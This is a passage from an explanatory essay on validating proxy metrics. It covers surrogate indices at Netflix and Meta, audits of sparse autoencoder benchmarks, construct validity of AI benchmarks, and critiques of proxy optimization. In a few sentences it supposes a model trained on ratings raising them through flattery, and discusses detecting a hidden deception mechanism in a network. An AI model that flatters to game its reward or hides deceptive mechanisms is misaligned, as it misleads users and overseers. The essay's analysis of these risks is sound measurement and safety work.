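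That won't be true everywhere. Clickbait, for example, can raise clicks and lower purchases even if people who click more also buy more, and the shared error would then favour the wrong proxy. Only about a tenth of the variation in Zalando's measured target effects was real, so companies with more precise measurements may get more from the correction. Measuring how good a proxy is, rather than just picking the best one, still requires correcting for the shared error.

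Noise also affects which proxy suits the next experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system to study this at Google. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the target's true effect:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\text{correlation of true effects}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance}/\text{variance of the proxy's true effects}}}$$

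Suppose one proxy has a true correlation of 0.9 and a noise ratio of 3, and another has a true correlation of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.2. Their qualities are 0.45 and 0.55, so the second is better. In an experiment with ten times as many users, both noise ratios are a tenth as large, and the qualities become 0.79 and 0.59. The first proxy is now better, although the true correlations haven't changed.

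### Combining several short-term measures

A change can affect the target in several ways, and a single proxy may capture only one of them. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) proposed combining several short-term outcomes to predict the long-term one. An analyst first fits a model $h(x, s)$ to older data that contain both kinds of outcome. The model predicts the long-term outcome from a person's background $x$ and short-term outcomes $s$. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in the new experiment. The difference between the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups is the estimated long-term effect.

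Athey and colleagues showed that, for a job-training programme in California, employment in the first six quarters could have predicted the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The prediction's standard error was 35% smaller than when they measured the long-term effect directly.

The estimate is unbiased only under three assumptions. People in the two groups of the new experiment must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The short-term outcomes together must meet Prentice's criterion. And people with the same background and short-term outcomes must have the same expected long-term outcome in the old data as in the new experiment.

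The second assumption is more plausible for many outcomes than for one, but using every available measure isn't necessarily best. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) treat the short-term measures as noisy readings of a few hidden quantities that determine the long-term effect. Estimating those hidden quantities worked better than using the measures most correlated with the long-term outcome.

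The third assumption is doubtful for many online services, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, so a model trained on ordinary usage data may overstate how much this week's activity affects next year's. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such data often gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign. A surrogate index can make this worse by giving a narrow confidence interval that doesn't account for failed assumptions, so the estimate looks very precise.

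### What online platforms have found

Online platforms are good places to test surrogates because the largest run more than 10,000 experiments a year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 200 A/B tests covering 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict each version's effect on that measure's 63-day average, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

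The 14-day predictions and the 63-day results led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure should be judged against the 79% that would come from always predicting no clear effect, since about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the 14-day predictions, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of the versions with such a benefit and none that were significantly harmful.

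Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster method is worthwhile. It finds 65% of the good changes, so getting the same benefit takes about 53% more experiments, but shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many.

However, this comparison probably overstates how well the prediction works. The 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, and both come from the same users, so they share chance errors. Provenzano found that using the same customers to make a decision and to measure its benefit more than doubled the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method.

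Most of the experts at the workshop thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft had looked for statistically significant reversals and found none. But the experts said reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to content quality. Facebook once removed several quality signals from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was 0.5% lower than in the comparison group after three weeks, but higher after three months.

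A proxy can also be right on average and wrong for some users. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) looks for user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall long-term outcome. In an advertising dataset, the best proxies gave the right overall direction in 100% of the experiments, but these reversals occurred in 13% of cases. In a video recommendation dataset, the figures were 97% and 68%.

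These figures are weak evidence of how well the proxies would separate good changes from bad ones. Amudala built the 80 experiments from public data. Fifty came from randomly dividing one advertising trial, so they all tested the same change. The long-term outcome favoured the change in 79 of the 80, and approving every change would have done as well as using the best proxies. The group figures are also hard to interpret because Amudala compared each group's proxy with the overall long-term outcome, not the group's own. If a change harms a group, a proxy that falls in that group is correct even when the overall outcome improves.

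*proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package from Meta that includes several of these checks. The package checks whether the cases with both measurements represent the whole population, whether the proxy matches the target for individual cases, whether it leads to the same overall conclusion as the target, and whether the relation holds across settings such as periods or countries. It recommends a correction only after finding a problem that the correction can fix, because correcting a proxy that is already accurate adds error.

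In four applications at Meta, the checks approved a proxy, sometimes after adjustment, and teams now use these proxies in about 7,500 experiments a year. About 7,000 of those concern conversions, such as purchases, that can take a long time to appear. In two other applications, the checks rejected every candidate, which in one case stopped a team from using a personalization model trained on biased outcomes. The 7,500 figure counts experiments that use an approved proxy, not experiments that compared a proxy with its target. One published case study validated a long-term proxy on 22 experiments.

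### Testing a proxy for training or evaluation

A model developer could use the same method to find out whether a benchmark predicts useful work. The developer would need to know how each of 20 or 30 past changes to the model affected both the benchmark score and the target, such as the share of solutions that maintainers accept. The small and large runs in *DataDecide* are paired measurements of this kind for pretraining data.

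The developer should measure a change's effects on the proxy and the target in ways that don't share chance errors. If both scores come from the same test questions, a lucky set of questions raises both. Using separate questions for each score avoids this. When comparing training methods, the developer can also train each version twice with different random seeds, then measure the proxy on one copy and the target on the other.

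What past experiments show also depends on which changes were measured. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies usually end experiments early if the effects are very large, especially when they are bad, so their long-term data contain few examples of serious harm. A model developer has the same problem if they measure the target only for changes that raised the benchmark score. To find out what happens to the target when the score falls, the developer has to measure it for some rejected changes too.

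Even a good collection of past changes may be little help in judging a proxy for a new kind of change. The experts at the workshop agreed that surrogates work well only for experiments of the same class, so one learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. One of them described a company that finds a correlation between activity at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise activity at 7 days, but not through the cause that linked it to activity at 60 days.

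Training a model on a proxy can raise the proxy in a different way than past changes did, an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal failure. Past changes may have raised users' ratings by making answers more helpful, so a plot of helpfulness against ratings could show an excellent $R^2$. A model trained directly on the ratings can raise them through flattery instead, and may push them beyond the range in which anyone has checked that relationship.

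### How wrong would the old relation have to be?

In recent work on the surrogate paradox, Hsiao and colleagues consider an old study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new one that measured only the surrogate. Most methods assume that the relation between surrogate and outcome is the same in both. Hsiao and colleagues instead generate many relations that differ from the old one by a limited amount, and calculate the treatment's effect in the new study under each one. They call the share of these effects that are harmful the "resilience probability", although a high value means that the paradox is more likely.

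In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose the old relation predicts a gain of 1 point. If the error in that prediction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2%. The chance rises to 16% if the standard deviation is 1 and 31% if it is 2. The new study can't show which standard deviation is right because it didn't measure the outcome, so someone has to judge how much the new relation could differ from the old one.

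Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so even a trial that measures everything can't show whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones who benefited. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses the surrogate in whatever way does best in the worst case consistent with the data. If the data can't rule out that the surrogate is misleading, the method gives it little or no weight. The method can adjust for a new population with a different mix of patients, but it assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics respond the same way in both populations. That assumption could fail for a new kind of treatment.

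A model developer with records of several kinds of change could base the judgement partly on evidence by fitting a separate line for each kind and checking how much the lines differ. If a difference that large would turn the predicted gain into a loss, the developer should measure the target for the new change before relying on the proxy. Sigerson and colleagues report that even one or a few long-term experiments can test an existing surrogate, although building a surrogate from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as it has components.

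## How can a proxy be checked when its target cannot be observed?

No one can directly observe how well a model "reasons" or which concepts a neural network uses internally, whereas a company that waits long enough can find out whether a change to its app raised renewals. Researchers therefore have no direct measurement of these targets to compare a proxy with, so they check the proxy indirectly. They can test it on an artificial case built to have a known answer, or on options whose order they already know. They can also repeat the measurement to see how much it varies, and test whether it separates options that differ.

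*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applied all of these checks to one set of proxies. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, called a latent, matches a feature the model uses, such as "this text is in French".

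Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers compare autoencoders using SAEBench, a suite of proxy metrics. Chanin audited six of them, including these three:

- *Sparse probing* trains a simple classifier to recognize a concept, such as a profession, from only a few latents. A newer version called sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of 5.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents most closely tied to gender.
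- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most for recognizing one profession, and measures whether this harms recognition of that profession more than of others.

Chanin set five requirements for a good metric. It should track true quality wherever that is known, rise during training, and give nearly the same score when repeated. Its scores should also differ between autoencoders by much more than its noise, and it should rank autoencoders the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable. No single group of autoencoders could test all five requirements, so Chanin ran three tests: scoring one autoencoder repeatedly, scoring autoencoders trained on synthetic data, and following others through training on a real language model.

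### Repeating the measurement

Chanin scored one published autoencoder five times on each metric, changing only the random seed. All the variation was therefore noise in the metric. If its standard deviation is $s$, the scores of two autoencoders measured once each must differ by at least

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be significant at the 95% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

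| Metric | Latents used or switched off | Average score | Noise, as a share of the score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 5 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing | 5 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

A TPP score measured with 50 latents would have to almost double before anyone could trust the improvement. With the standard 10 latents, the noise was 39% of the score.

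A proxy needs low noise, but low noise alone is little evidence that it tracks its target. For example, the number of letters in an autoencoder's name is repeatable and distinguishes many autoencoders, but gives no information about their features.

### Using an order that is already known

An autoencoder should get better as it trains, so a measure of its quality should rise. Chanin trained four autoencoders of different designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them with SCR and TPP throughout training. Both scores fell as training went on when 500 latents were switched off. TPP rose at its standard setting, but it fell for all four autoencoders when 50 or more latents were switched off. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting.

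SCR and TPP are more likely at fault than the features, because sparse probing, sae-probes and the error in reconstructing the original activity all improved on the same autoencoders. Training could still have made the features worse.

Damaging a model on purpose also creates a known order, because the damaged version should score lower than the original. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which latents are active, and a decoder, which stores the direction each latent stands for. Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions so that they no longer matched the latents. The SCR score dropped from 0.208 to about zero, as it should, but the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 because sae-probes never uses the decoder.

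Sae-probes, the metric that did best in the audit overall, can't detect a ruined decoder, although a metric that failed elsewhere can. Someone who relies on sae-probes should also check the reconstruction error, which depends on both the encoder and the decoder.

### Building a case with a known answer

Chanin used synthetic data to test whether the metrics track true quality. As with a gold reward, the experimenter decides what the truth is. The data came from an artificial model with 16,384 known features, each a direction in space. Every example is the sum of its active features, each with a random strength. The model imitates a language model by making some features much more common than others and letting some be active only when a broader "parent" feature is active.

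Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The autoencoders received only the sums as input, not the features. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for roughly the most common quarter of the features.

The main measure of true quality pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages how closely their directions agree:

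$$\text{true quality} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\cos(w_j, d_j)\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $d_j$ is the direction of its paired feature. A perfect autoencoder scores 1, and the 35 trained ones scored between 0.56 and 0.79.

Sparse probing with 16 latents had a rank correlation with true quality of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the kind of task. TPP at its standard setting had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, so at the larger setting better autoencoders tended to score worse.

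Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder directly from the true features. Despite the correlation of 0.65, SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones, so a researcher who chose designs by SCR would have rejected it.

On tasks that involved one common feature, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99% on sparse probing, even though the autoencoders varied widely in true quality. The metric can therefore identify poor autoencoders but can barely distinguish between good ones.

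This test's main limit is that synthetic data may not resemble the activity of a real network. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of the artificial model, in which features were more common, less common or more variable in strength. SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, and sparse probing's from 1.00 to zero. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so these figures are rough. They still show that the result depends on details of the artificial model, and nobody knows which variant is closest to a language model.

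Passing a test on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence that a metric works on real networks. Failing is more informative, because a metric that doesn't identify good features when the data are sums of features is unlikely to do better on messier data. The falling SCR and TPP scores on a real model also suggest that these two metrics are unreliable.

### Separating similar options

Most researchers compare small variations on one design, which is harder than comparing different designs. Chanin trained four autoencoders that differed in a single setting, three times each with different random seeds, and calculated 34 scores for each. The four variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven scores. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and two came from sae-probes. On many of the other 27 scores, including SCR and TPP at several settings, a different variant scored best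 with each seed.

A metric that shows no difference between two variants may be right, because they may be equally good. But the metrics also produced different rankings, whose average correlation was 0.44 for the four different designs and only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

Chanin advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable metric tested, probably because it uses many datasets and fits the classifiers more carefully. Even sae-probes separated the similar variants poorly. The tests on real models also involved training on only one language model, so the results may differ for others.

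### What a simplified model can miss

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders and related networks to build replacement models, which imitate a language model using parts that are easier to understand. They study the replacement and draw conclusions about the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of this research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), calls the difficulty with this step the proxy fidelity problem.

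Two networks can give the same outputs while working differently. For example, to check whether a sum of whole numbers is even, one program could add the numbers and look at the last digit, while another could count how many are odd. Someone who studied only the second program would find no step that adds the numbers, and could wrongly conclude that the first has none either. Similarly, the replacement could lack a mechanism for deception that the original has. It can also contain mechanisms that the original lacks.

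Finding nothing is still some evidence of absence, but how much depends on how often the replacement would reveal a mechanism that exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a deception mechanism, and the replacement would reveal it 60% of the time and never show a false one. If researchers find nothing, the chance falls to $0.04/0.94$, or about 4%. At a 95% detection rate, it would fall to about 0.6%. Nobody knows the real detection rate. Researchers could estimate it by planting known mechanisms in models and counting how many the method finds, but planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

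Barez and colleagues suggest testing claims about mechanisms on the original network through interchange interventions. Suppose the network adds three numbers, and researchers infer from the replacement that one of the network's components stores the sum of the first two. They run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copy that component's activity from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the first run should now give 9 + 3 = 12. This test can confirm a mechanism that researchers have proposed, but it can't rule out one nobody has thought of. Barez and colleagues also suggest looking for a mathematical limit on how much two networks' internal workings can differ when one reconstructs the other's activity to a given accuracy.

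### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as personality. They call such a thing a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) proposes applying this approach to computer systems, and treats validity as a matter of degree that rests on several kinds of evidence.

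Their first check is reliability. They describe a statistical model that scored a New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the model was probably measuring something else.

They also ask whether a measure covers everything relevant to the construct, whether it agrees with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity), and whether it differs from measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). Agreement can mislead if the measures share a flaw. Two tools that predict reoffending from arrest records will probably agree, but their agreement doesn't show that either predicts crime, because some crimes never lead to an arrest and some arrests are mistaken.

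*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Being scored in the same way predicted whether two benchmarks would produce similar rankings better than being meant to measure the same thing.

The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, seemed to measure the wrong thing. It is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

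If developers improve reasoning and knowledge together, even perfect tests of each will rank models similarly, so similar rankings don't prove that the tests measure one ability. To check whether they do, researchers would need models strong in reasoning and weak in knowledge, or the reverse. Desai and colleagues also warn that weak agreement among safety benchmarks may mean only that safety has several parts.

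Few benchmark designers rule out such problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined the construct they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The construct had several parts in 61.2% of cases. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

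About half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, though the reviewers' count included arguments that a design reflected what users want. The percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Researchers can compare a coding benchmark's tests with maintainers' judgments, but for an ability such as reasoning, the only evidence may be patterns of agreement and arguments about definitions.

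### Is there a true quantity at all?

All of these checks assume that the target is well defined, and sometimes it isn't. Even on synthetic data with known features, Chanin needed a second measure of quality, of whether latents become active at the right times. On tasks with a single common feature, sparse probing with 16 latents correlated at 0.49 with the first measure and −0.22 with the second. Chanin counted a metric as successful if it tracked either measure, but someone who cared about timing would have judged sparse probing differently.

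The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a broader criticism of metrics in *Value Capture* (2024), which describes people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming and who adopt a simple outside measure in their place. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that "the simplified version takes over". In one of his examples, some American law schools used to focus on academic research and others on serving poor communities, so applicants had to think about which they wanted. Once a magazine ranked the schools on one scale, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into. A more accurate ranking wouldn't solve this problem, because the schools had been pursuing different goals.

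Nguyen objects to using a proxy when people no longer check it against anything else. He doesn't object to someone counting steps for a few months, then asking whether they feel healthier and dropping the count if they don't.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but points out that proxies let people make decisions when their full values are too complicated to measure. He therefore asks when maximizing a proxy leads to a worse outcome. His answer builds on the model in which an optimizer sacrifices whatever the proxy omits, but it doesn't require a true quantity with a definite size.

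In one of his examples, people care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The value of a state is $x + y$, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy pushes beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. The total therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the state started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started with 2 of each.

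Neth proves that maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. This condition involves only comparisons between states, so replacing $x + y$ with its square would change the values but not the conclusions. Not every pair of states has to be comparable, so the result can hold even when some goals cannot be ranked against each other.

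This answers the objection that value has no natural scale. It doesn't fully answer Nguyen's point that some values are still forming, because the model assumes that the order of states stays fixed while the optimizer works.

Anyone who chooses between two models ranks them, even if they never state how they weigh different qualities. Suppose model A scores 80 for solving problems and 60 for refusing dangerous requests, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B averages higher, at 72.5 to 70. If problem-solving counts twice as much, A averages higher, at 73.3 to 71.7. No experiment can show which weighting measures a "good assistant", and a hospital and a game studio could reasonably choose differently. But once a developer has stated the weights, they have a definite target and can test whether a measure that takes less work to collect ranks models the same way.

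Jacobs and Wallach say that people can measure contested ideas such as fairness as long as they state which understanding of the idea they are using. They recommend arguing about that choice openly, as a question of values, instead of hiding it in a formula.

The criterion can change as people learn. When a model passes a test of intelligence and sceptics say the test missed the point, others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks moving them is often reasonable, because the test was only a proxy. For a particular decision, though, the developer should fix the criterion before seeing the scores. Otherwise they could choose weights that make their favourite model win.
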